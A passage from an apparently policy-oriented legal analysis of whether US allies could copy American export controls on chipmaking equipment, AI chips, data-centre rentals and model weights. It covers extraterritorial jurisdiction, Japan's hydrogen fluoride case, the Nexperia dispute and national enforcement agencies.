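| Nationality | One of its citizens or companies is responsible | The US persons rule |
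| Effects | Conduct abroad has substantial consequences there | A foreign cartel that raises prices at home |
| Protection of security | Conduct abroad threatens its security or basic functions | Forging its currency abroad |

*Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman 2007) also covers universal jurisdiction and jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality, but neither is very relevant to the chip trade.

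Governments rarely dispute jurisdiction based on territory or nationality, but jurisdiction based on the domestic effects of foreign conduct is more controversial. Gerber argues in *Beyond Balancing* that it conflicts with the traditional view, which ties a state's power to its territory. The EU nevertheless uses a version of it in competition law. In its 2017 Intel judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that the EU may act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

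The Foreign Direct Product Rule is hard to justify by territory or nationality, the usual grounds for jurisdiction. When a South Korean company sells a Korean-made tool to a Chinese factory, no American takes part and nothing happens in the United States. The rule relies on the American origin of a machine or design used to make the tool, as if the goods themselves had American nationality. The sale's effects on the United States are also indirect, because they depend on what the factory makes and who uses it.

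The best argument for the rule is that it protects security, since advanced chips have military uses. But states have traditionally used this argument against direct threats such as spying. As with the US persons rule, it is much weaker for factories that make phone chips. In *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) finds that as the rule expands, it is increasingly in tension with international and US law. Teter also thinks companies are unlikely to challenge it and win, so the courts may never settle the question.

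A Dutch court ruled on an earlier version of the American claim. In June 1982, to hinder a Soviet gas pipeline, the United States extended its controls on oil and gas equipment to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and foreign companies using US technology. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver seismic sensors to a French buyer because they were meant for the Soviet Union. That September, a court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them. The court held that Sensor was a Dutch company, and that neither US security nor effects in the United States justified applying the American rule to it. The United States lifted the pipeline measures in November.

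### What allied law covers outside its own territory

Allied governments control some transactions abroad, mostly when one of their own residents takes part. Article 6 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation requires a broker in the EU to get a licence to arrange the sale of a listed item between two countries outside the EU, but only if the authority has informed the broker that the item may be meant for a use in the Article 4 catch-all, such as weapons of mass destruction. Article 7 lets authorities stop listed goods passing through the EU only if they may be meant for one of the same uses. Japan requires its residents to get permission to arrange arms sales between foreign countries, or sales of other listed goods that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction.

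A Dutch trader could therefore arrange the sale of a South Korean etching tool to a Chinese phone-chip factory without a Dutch licence.

Governments can also attach conditions to an export licence. If a German company wants to sell a listed etching tool to a factory in Malaysia, the German authority can ask for a statement of who will use the tool and for what, and can require the factory to promise not to resell it without German consent.

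If the Malaysian factory breaks its promise and sells the tool to China, the German authorities can refuse licences for its future orders, and the German company may be able to sue for breach of contract. But Germany normally cannot prosecute the factory for the resale, whereas the United States treats the resale of an American tool as a re-export that may need a licence. A re-export condition works best for large machines, because a buyer that violates the condition may lose its supply of parts.

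The EU has gone further in its sanctions on Russia. Exporters of certain goods must ban re-export to Russia in their contracts, and EU companies must make their "best efforts" to ensure that foreign companies they own or control do not undermine the sanctions. Because both duties fall on the EU company, they avoid most of the objections to the US rule.

Without such a duty, a country's export controls usually do not cover goods made by its companies' foreign subsidiaries. If a Japanese toolmaker's Malaysian subsidiary builds a cleaning tool in Malaysia and sells it to China, Japan's control list does not apply. Japan's trade act does cover what a Japanese company's employees and agents do abroad on its business, but a subsidiary is normally a separate company under local law.

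Japan can intervene earlier, because the parent needs METI's permission to send listed designs or production methods to Malaysia. METI could refuse, or allow the transfer only if the subsidiary agrees not to sell the resulting tools to China, but it must do so before the subsidiary has the technology.

Allied governments have even less control over goods that unrelated foreign companies make with allied equipment, such as the processors from the Taiwanese chipmaker.

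### Japan's controls on hydrogen fluoride

CSIS's main example of why this gap matters is Japan's dispute with South Korea. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for three chipmaking materials: photoresist for lithography, fluorinated polyimide, and hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis as showing that, because Japan had no direct product rule, its firms "simply relocated production" to subsidiaries in South Korea.

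The study appears on the World Bank's website, but its authors worked at Hokkaido University and RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, used monthly trade data from January 2017 to May 2021. They compared Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries, before and after the controls. In simplified form, their model was:

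log of exports = β × (hydrogen fluoride, to South Korea, after the controls) + the same term for the other two materials + adjustments for product, country and month

The estimate of β was −2.111, which means that hydrogen fluoride exports were 87.9% lower in value than the model would otherwise predict (e^−2.111 ≈ 0.121). Makioka and Zhang still found the drop when they instead compared these exports with a weighted mix of similar trade flows.

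They found no such fall for photoresist or polyimide. The photoresist controls covered only the type used with EUV machines, and in December 2019 METI allowed three-year bulk licences for some sales. Samsung also reportedly began buying photoresist from a joint venture in Belgium partly owned by the Japanese supplier JSR, so a Japanese company could supply the material from a country the controls did not cover.

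South Korea replaced some of the missing hydrogen fluoride with imports from elsewhere:

| Supplier | South Korean imports in 2018 | Estimated change after the controls |
|---|---|---|
| China | $144.6 million | +7% |
| Japan | $73.1 million | −88% |
| Taiwan | $9.1 million | +144% |
| United States | $0.6 million | +282% |

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States also rose, by 94.6%. Makioka and Zhang suggest that some of these exports may have gone on to South Korea. But South Korea had bought so little from the United States that even a several-fold increase would have replaced only a small part of the Japanese supply. Production inside South Korea probably replaced more of it.

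The evidence that Japanese firms moved production to South Korea is weaker than the trade results. Makioka and Zhang collected financial reports from four Japanese-owned companies there. On average, their investment grew by 55.6% from 2018 to 2019, and their sales grew by 21.2% from 2019 to 2020. Sales at their Japanese parents fell. With only four companies, Makioka and Zhang did no statistical test, and they call the pattern for the parents "only suggestive evidence". The annual figures also combine investment from before and after the controls began in July 2019. Makioka and Zhang acknowledge in their slides that the subsidiaries' sales were already changing before that month.

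Other evidence also points to some shift in supply. The case study *Three Core Items under Strengthened Export Controls* reports that Japanese firms switched to producing in South Korea or shipped through subsidiaries in China and Taiwan. South Korean companies also expanded after their government announced 7.8 trillion won of investment in strategic products over seven years. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* that South Korean firms able to make the controlled materials increased their physical assets but not their research spending.

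The dispute also hurt Japanese suppliers. Shares in two hydrogen fluoride producers, Morita and Stella Chemifa, fell by 20% and 16% in its first weeks, according to KEI's *Disrupting Supply Chains*.

CSIS is probably right that production by subsidiaries weakened the controls, but the lack of a direct product rule is only part of the explanation. METI's 2019 announcement also required individual licences for technology to make the three materials, so Japan could have stopped its companies from sending new production methods to South Korea. But this control did not cover subsidiaries that already had the technology. To stop them, Japan would have had to regulate the sale of South Korean-made goods from one company in South Korea to another.

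### Whether allies could write their own direct product rules

Allied governments would almost certainly need new legislation to copy the American rule:

| | Transactions abroad that its law covers now | What a direct product rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including the Netherlands and Germany | Brokering and transit for weapons-related uses | An amendment to the Dual-Use Regulation, or sanctions |
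| Japan | Some brokering by residents, and business that Japanese companies do abroad | An amendment to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| South Korea | Brokering of listed goods | An amendment to the Foreign Trade Act |
| Taiwan | Transit through its ports and free-trade zones | An amendment to the Foreign Trade Act |
| United Kingdom | Some trade by British people and companies abroad | An amendment to the Export Control Act 2002 |

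The Netherlands could not use Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which allows national controls on exports, to control a processor going from Taiwan to China. The Regulation defines an export as something leaving the EU, and the processor never enters the EU.

A new statute would still need a basis in international law. Every chip made with EUV depends on a Dutch product, ASML's machine, which would give the Netherlands a stronger factual link than the United States relies on in many cases. The US rule can cover a Korean tool, for example, because it contains one cheap chip.

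However, being essential to production is not one of the recognised grounds, so the Netherlands would have to argue that the sale of the Taiwanese processor threatens Dutch security. An October 2020 memo from the Dutch defence ministry, cited by CSIS, offers some support for this argument. The ministry concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to face advanced weapons. But the memo was about technology leaving the Netherlands. Applying its reasoning to every chip made with that technology would bring the Netherlands close to the American position that the court in The Hague rejected in 1982.

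Japan would have a weaker case for controlling chips made with Tokyo Electron machines, because chipmakers can buy some similar equipment elsewhere. According to Makioka and Zhang, three American companies supplied about 40% of the world's chipmaking equipment, while ASML and Tokyo Electron together supplied another 30%. A Japanese rule could lead chipmakers to choose American tools where possible. Bauer and Pandya make the same criticism of US controls in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*.

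The Netherlands could enforce a rule more easily than most countries by refusing machines and parts to a chipmaker that ignored it. That threat would be credible against a company like TSMC, but carrying it out would damage ASML's business and Europe's chip supply.

A leading chipmaker uses American, Dutch and Japanese machines on the same wafer. If all three governments had direct product rules, one sale of processors from Taiwan to China could need three foreign licences as well as any Taiwanese one. The governments could avoid this overlap by recognising one another's decisions, but they would first have to agree on which sales to refuse.

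A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Allies could require their toolmakers to control what their foreign subsidiaries sell, as the EU does in its Russia sanctions, and could put conditions on new licences for machines and technology. This would cover the Japanese toolmaker's subsidiary in Malaysia, but it would cover the Taiwanese processors only if the chipmaker had accepted a condition on what it could do with the machine's output. It would not cover machines already in use.

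### The EU blocking statute

The EU has long objected to foreign laws that apply to European companies' business elsewhere. Its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the Commission gives permission. It also lets companies claim compensation for losses those laws cause. The EU adopted the statute in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran.

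The 2018 annex covers US measures on Cuba and Iran but not the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so the statute does not stop a European toolmaker from complying with that rule by refusing orders from China. The Commission could add the rule to the annex by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objected. ASML would then face penalties in either Europe or the United States, whether or not it complied. It depends on American suppliers, including its own subsidiary Cymer, so a ban on compliance could hurt it more than the US rule does. The United States also exempts toolmakers in many EU countries, which gives those countries' governments less reason to use the statute.

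The EU's blocking statute applies to foreign laws, so it would not legally prevent the EU from adopting its own direct product rule. But its preamble describes the extraterritorial application of the listed laws as a violation of international law. The EU would have to explain why it could regulate a Taiwanese chipmaker when the United States could not regulate a European company trading with Cuba. It could argue that advanced chips, unlike ordinary trade with Cuba, have military uses. That difference is real, but the United States could defend its own chip rules on the same grounds.

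### China's rule on foreign-made goods

China has already claimed a power like the American one. Article 49 of its regulation on dual-use items, in force since December 2024, lets the commerce ministry apply the regulation to transfers between foreign countries. The power covers specified Chinese items and foreign-made goods that contain them or are made with specified Chinese technology. The ministry can limit the controls to particular destinations or buyers.

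China used this kind of power most widely on 9 October 2025, when it announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, this was the first time China's commerce ministry had required foreign companies to get licences for exports between countries outside China. For some products, Chinese rare earths worth 0.1% of the product's value would have triggered the requirement, whereas the American de minimis rule normally allows 25% US content for sales to China. A Dutch machine with Chinese magnets could have needed a Chinese licence to be shipped to Taiwan.

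The rule on foreign-made goods had little time to operate. China suspended six announcements made that October, including the rare earth controls, for a year from 7 November 2025 (Jones Day, 2025). The suspension included the licence requirement for transfers of certain foreign-made goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. China has since extended its suspension of the rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026).

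China did not suspend Article 49 itself, and has continued to threaten foreign resellers. In January 2026, when it banned dual-use exports that would strengthen Japan's military, it warned that companies in any country could face legal action for passing Chinese items to the banned Japanese users. If allies adopted their own direct product rules, they would find it harder to object to such measures on principle.

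### Nexperia and emergency powers over a company

The Dutch government has also tried to control decisions inside a company with operations abroad. On 30 September 2025 it intervened in Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, because it feared Europe could lose the company's technology and production. It used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies in an emergency. Its order allowed the economics minister to block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or the supply of its chips to Europe.

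Export control law would not have given the minister this power. A licence requirement can stop controlled goods or technology from leaving the country, but it does not let a minister overrule a decision to close a factory or replace a manager. Nexperia also makes mostly simple chips that are not on control lists. The Goods Availability Act is in turn a poor substitute for export controls, because it is meant to keep goods available rather than to deny them to certain buyers.

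The government suspended its order in November 2025, but a separate case under company law continued. In October 2025, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who founded Wingtech. Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the court ordered further measures to protect Nexperia from interference by Wingtech. The court barred Wingtech from interfering in daily operations and told it to withdraw certain claims in a Chinese court, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). The officials it appointed to oversee Nexperia are now looking for possible investors, Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported.

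These powers have worked poorly in China. Nexperia's Chinese operations stopped following instructions from the Dutch head office in 2025. In September 2026 Wingtech disclosed that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Wingtech says the Dutch court's November ruling has no legal effect in China, although the company could face penalties of up to €300 million for disobeying it, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

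A rule that made allied toolmakers responsible for their foreign subsidiaries could meet the same resistance in China, where a local court might order a subsidiary to keep supplying its customers. The rule would be easier to apply in Malaysia or Singapore, as long as local law did not forbid subsidiaries from obeying their parent companies.

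## AI chips, rented computing power and model weights

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced AI chips may still be able to rent them in a foreign data centre, or obtain the weights of a model that another company has trained. US allies' control lists now cover the most powerful chips, but their export laws hardly cover rented chips or model weights.

### What the chip entries cover

The US, EU and Japanese entries for AI chips all use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The European Commission's list of November 2025 defines it this way:

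TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply a chip's advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The exporter must use the speed for ordinary "dense" data, not the higher speed that manufacturers often advertise, which applies only when many of the numbers are zero.

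Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on dense data, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

The US entry, 3A090, has covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more since late 2023. It also covers some less powerful chips if their TPP is high for their size, which stops designers from avoiding the control by replacing one large chip with several small, fast ones. EU entry 3A501.a.16 starts at a TPP of 6,000 and has no size-based test. Japan's entry also starts at 6,000, but it covers only chips that can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

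| Nvidia chip | TPP | Exchange with other chips | US entry | EU entry (2025 text) | Japanese entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 GB/s | Covered | Covered | Covered |

All three entries cover the H200 and the newer B200, but they differ on older chips. The Japanese entry does not cover the H800, one of the chips Nvidia slowed down for China, because its connections are too slow.

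The EU list also has an older entry for "neural network integrated circuits" with no speed threshold. The Commission added a note to that entry referring exporters of powerful processors to 3A501, which suggests that the Commission does not expect the older entry to cover general AI chips.

3A501 should still cover the H200 after the Commission's November 2026 additions, which may also have extended it to chips just below the 2025 threshold. If the British version of the 500 series uses the EU's 2025 threshold, it covers the H200 and B200 but not the A100.

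TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so the EU entry matters mainly for resale. It covers both new and used chips, and a companion entry, 4A507, covers computers that contain them. A German company that wanted to sell its old H200 servers to a Chinese buyer would need a German licence, and usually an American one too.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications for H200 chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming denial, with a 25% tariff and a limit on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. An ally that refused all such sales would now be stricter than the United States.

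### Malaysia's permit for US-origin chips

Malaysia used section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for unlisted goods, to control AI chips. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. Section 12 requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) attributes the controls to pressure from Washington.

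The ministry could require permits immediately because the catch-all provision in section 12 was already law. But a catch-all normally depends on what the exporter knows about a particular sale, whereas the announcement required a permit for a whole class of chips. An exporter with a harmless buyer could argue that section 12 does not cover the sale. Adding the chips to Malaysia's control list would remove the doubt.

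The term "US origin" is also unclear. An American company designs the H200, but a Taiwanese company makes it, and customs rules often assign origin to the place of manufacture. The ministry presumably meant chips that fall under US export rules. If so, a Chinese-designed AI chip of any power could pass through a Malaysian port without this permit.

The permit rule applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, so it does not apply when a customer in China remotely uses chips in a Malaysian data centre.

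### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

Chinese companies have a strong reason to rent computing power, because they cannot avoid US controls by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy AI chips. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a US licence to receive the chips in any country, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

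When a customer rents a chip, the chip stays in the data centre. The customer sends code and data over the internet, the chip does the calculations, and the customer downloads the results. Export laws generally cover goods that leave a territory, and software or technology that someone sends abroad. The data centre's owner has supplied a service, and the code and results belong to the customer.

US law had the same gap. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer. Introl reported that in January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close the gap.

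BIS also began using its existing licences for this purpose. Under its January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, companies applying to export certain chips must list any remote users headquartered in China or seven other places. They must also show that the recipient will screen its customers.

### The US rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese customers. Its stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

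Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, equivalent to 759 H200s or 334 B200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one.

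The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. US law can treat a change in an item's use abroad as an "in-country transfer", even if the item does not move. If a data centre starts renting chips to Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. A company that began renting out chips in 2025 could reasonably object that no rule limited such rentals at the time.

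BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same security threat. This exemption will be hard to check because a customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender system to training a language model, and the data-centre operator may not be able to see which the customer is doing.

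The rule also requires a licence to send these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS can therefore ask most other data-centre owners in these countries about their customers before the owners receive any new chips.

### A Chinese customer in a Johor data centre

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 1,000 H200s to train a commercial chatbot. The chips are in a Dutch company's data centre in Johor, Malaysia. They came directly from Taiwan in 2025 and will stay in Johor.

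The rental needs a US licence because 1,000 H200s have a combined TPP of 15,824,000. If the developer rented only 700, the total would be 11,076,800 and the remote-access rule would not require a licence.

The Dutch owner does not need a Dutch licence. The chips have never been in the EU, so renting them out cannot be an export from it. Malaysia's permit rule does not apply either, because the chips do not leave the country.

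In a similar case in 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Singapore's Megaspeed, had operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). On 12 November the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company bought the chips for its own use in data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

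His government soon changed its approach. Six days later he told data centres to comply with the new US rule, and Malaysia was by then investigating Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Megaspeed has denied that it was used to get around US controls.

BIS then put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on the Entity List. Tan reported that Malaysia's investment authority responded by preparing to advise data centres not to host these companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. The advice would cover services as well as goods, but a data centre that ignored it would not necessarily break Malaysian law.

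### Whether allies could control rentals

Malaysia has the simplest legal basis for a binding rule, because the data centre is on its territory. Without treating the rental as an export, it could pass a law requiring data centres to report their large foreign customers or get permission to serve them. The government is already considering a law that would require companies planning data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they will bring in.

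Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A strict law could drive away Chinese customers, but US restrictions could leave new data centres without chips. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the minister said on 18 November that Malaysia was asking US officials what the rule meant for services to third parties.

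Current EU law provides only a narrow basis for controlling chip rentals. The Dual-Use Regulation's definition of technical assistance ends with "any other technical service", which might include renting out a listed chip. But Article 8 controls such assistance only for the uses in the Article 4 catch-all, so it would not cover a rental to a chatbot developer. Article 9 does not cover services.

A member state could still attach a condition to an export licence. If the Dutch company shipped H200 servers from Rotterdam to Johor, the Dutch authority could make it promise to keep rentals to Chinese companies within a set limit. Such a condition would resemble the American approach of January 2026. It would not cover chips that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, as most probably do.

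As with repairs, a general rule would need an amendment to the Regulation or sanctions adopted unanimously. In October 2025, the EU used sanctions to restrict Russia's access to European AI and high-performance computing services. Sanctions can bind EU companies wherever they operate.

Japan may be able to do more under its existing statute. Besides its rules on technology, Article 25 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives the government power over services that residents provide to non-residents. Japan used the Act in 2022 to restrict accounting and other services to Russia. If a Japanese company owned the Johor data centre and signed the contract itself, the government might be able to require permission for the rental. The power is meant for carrying out treaties, joining international efforts for peace, or following a special Cabinet decision on Japan's security, so using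 it to license cloud customers routinely would stretch its purpose.

British law may be the easiest to adapt. Section 3 of the Export Control Act 2002 allows ministers to control technical assistance, which includes services connected with the use of any goods. Renting out a chip is arguably such a service. Current controls on assistance cover only weapons-related uses, so ministers would have to make a new order and justify it by one of the Act's purposes, such as national security.

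The Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom can each regulate their own companies but have no direct product rule, so a control on the data centre's owner would be easier for them to defend than a control on the chip.

### The US control on model weights

When training ends, the developer in Johor can download the model's weights to China. The United States briefly had a rule restricting such transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) added a control, entry 4E091, on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A new version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule extended the control to weights that foreign companies produced with advanced US-controlled chips.

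The chatbot would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. If the 1,000 H200s worked at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, they would need about eight years to do 10²⁶ calculations:

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 250 million seconds

A cluster can therefore be well above the 2026 rental rule's limit and still be unable to train, in a reasonable time, a model that the 2025 rule on weights would have covered.

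For larger models, BIS expected cloud companies to help enforce the control. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a provider could share responsibility for a customer's violation, so BIS expected it to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and to apply for a licence if necessary.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS abandoned it that month after industry and US partners protested against the whole framework, and has since rescinded it. Allies therefore no longer have a US control on model weights to match.

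### Whether allied law could cover weights

An ally that wanted its own export control on model weights would first have to decide how to classify them. Export laws divide information into software and technology, and weights do not fit easily into either.

The EU list defines software as one or more programs, meaning sequences of instructions for a computer. Weights are numbers that a program uses. A developer could argue that they are data, like the figures in a spreadsheet. A government could answer that they are part of the software because the program cannot work without them. The government's argument is stronger if the developer sends both in one package.

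Under the EU list, technology has to relate to goods. A chatbot is not a good, so its weights would probably fall outside this definition. The weights of a model built to design controlled chips would fit the definition better. US law defines technology more broadly, to cover information needed for an "item", which can include software. This made it easier for BIS to classify weights as technology.

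The classification matters because the EU's definition of an export covers electronic transmission only of software and technology. If model weights were neither, a new list entry might stop someone from carrying them out of the EU on a disk but not from sending them over the internet. The definitions are part of the list, so the Commission could close this gap by amending them through the same procedure it used for the 500 series. A member state could try to close it for its own national entry under Article 9.

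Japan would face a similar difficulty, because Article 25 ties technology to particular kinds of goods, and a general-purpose model has no obvious connection to any one kind. The British Act is more flexible because it covers information that can be used in connection with developing, producing or using any goods. A model that can help engineers design machines arguably meets that test.

Allied rules also exempt published information. Under the EU list, software and technology need no licence if they are "in the public domain", meaning available with no restrictions on passing them on except copyright. This would exempt most models whose weights anyone can download. It would still allow a control on closed weights, and the American control of 2025 was limited in much the same way. A developer could escape either control by publishing its model, which would give every Chinese company access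 to it.

A further exemption covers software on general retail sale that users can install without much help, but it does not cover technology. If a company sold copies of its model weights to any paying customer, the weights might need a licence if they counted as technology but not if they counted as software.

Even a well-drafted control on weights would not cover a Chinese customer who uses a closed model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's server and the customer receives only the model's answers.

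## Licensing offices, investigations and penalties

Suppose a toolmaker applies for a licence to ship a listed etching machine to a trading company in Malaysia. The trading company has no factory, and its director also runs a business in Shanghai, so officials suspect the machine will go on to China.

The licensing office can ask who will use the machine, consult the intelligence services and refuse the licence. If the toolmaker ships the machine anyway, customs officers may stop it at the port. Investigators then collect emails and bank records, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. These bodies do the work in each country:

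| Country | Decides on the licence | Investigates | Prosecutes | Longest ordinary prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The foreign ministry, through a customs office called the CDIU | A specialist customs team and the fiscal investigation service, FIOD | Public Prosecution Service | 6 years |
| Germany | BAFA | Customs investigators | State prosecutors | 5 years |
| Japan | METI | Police | Public prosecutors | 7 years |
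| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau | District prosecutors | 5 years, for restricted destinations |
| United States | BIS | BIS and other federal agents | Justice Department | 20 years |

Germany and Japan allow longer sentences in aggravated cases.

In Taiwan, shipping the etcher to Malaysia without a licence normally leads only to an administrative penalty, because Malaysia is not a restricted area. The shipment is a crime if prosecutors can show that the toolmaker was really exporting to China, because etchers are among the 12 types of equipment that Taiwan restricts for China.

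In the United States, a single agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes the rules, decides on licences and employs its own investigators. In February, it told Congress that it handles both civil and criminal enforcement (BIS, 2026). It can impose a civil fine without going to a criminal court. Allied authorities have some similar powers. Japan's METI can ban a company from exporting for up to three years, and German customs authorities can fine an exporter up to €500,000 for a negligent violation.

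When the police and the licensing office are separate, they may interpret a control differently. In 2020, for example, Japanese police arrested three executives of the spray-dryer manufacturer Ohkawara Kakohki for exporting without a licence. One of them died of cancer before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2021. In May 2025 the Tokyo High Court held that the police and prosecutors had acted unlawfully.

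### What the European Commission does

The European Commission does not issue licences, and it cannot search, fine or prosecute an exporter. The EU Dual-Use Regulation leaves penalties to each member state and requires only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. If a member state fails to enforce the Regulation, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, but this does not punish the exporter.

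In practice, the European Commission helps national authorities work together. It runs an electronic system for exchanging licensing information and chairs a group of national experts. Enforcement agencies met six times in 2024 through a separate mechanism, according to the Commission.

The EU has gone further for sanctions, with a 2024 directive that requires member states to make most serious violations a crime and to set the maximum fine for companies at no less than €40 million or 5% of worldwide turnover. The directive covers a chipmaking machine shipped to Russia in breach of sanctions, but not one shipped to China without a licence.

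### Licences, refusals and staff

EU member states reported 487 cases in 2024 in which national authorities refused permission to export, worth €0.2 billion in total. A European Commission news item calls these cases "transactions", but the underlying report calls them denials. The total of 487 does not include smuggling cases, punished companies or 13 refusals for cyber-surveillance items.

Dividing 487 by the year's 133,470 authorisations and notifications gives a refusal rate of about 0.4%, which is misleading. Most of the 133,470 were uses of general authorisations, for which officials do not judge each sale. A comparison with individual licences is more useful:

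487 refusals ÷ (487 refusals + 18,549 individual licences) ≈ 2.6%

This is only an estimate, because some refusals may have been for other kinds of licence. A low rate does not necessarily mean that officials are lenient, because companies that expect a refusal may not apply.

China was the largest destination for individual licences, accounting for €9.6 billion, or 36% of their value. But 47% of the value of all authorised trade was under global licences, which let one exporter make many shipments, often to several countries. The Commission does not break down the value of global licences by destination, so readers cannot tell from its report how much listed equipment the EU authorised for China.

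The member states reported 415 full-time staff directly involved in administering the controls, an average of about 15 per country. National authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits in 2024. They reported 270 infringements, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. The increase could reflect more violations or better detection.

BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in funding in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Lokmat Times. Its work led to $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties and more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures. The Commission reports the number of European penalties but not their amounts, so the totals cannot be compared.

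Even BIS considers itself short of investigators. The law firm Torres Trade Law reports that the president's budget request for 2027 would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 posts. The new posts would nearly equal the number of people who administer dual-use controls across the EU, although the two figures cover different work.

### Obstacles to joint enforcement

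Governments can most easily help one another with an investigation when the act is an offence in both countries, which is often not the case for exports to Chinese companies.

In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without the required US licence between September 2020 and September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Germany has no list of restricted buyers, so unless the products were on a control list or had a use covered by a catch-all control, the same sales were lawful there and German prosecutors had no grounds to investigate.

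Bosch has a large American business to protect, so it had good reason to settle. A small German trading company might ignore BIS. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are also crimes under their own law, and Germany extradites its own citizens only to other EU countries and international courts. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States.

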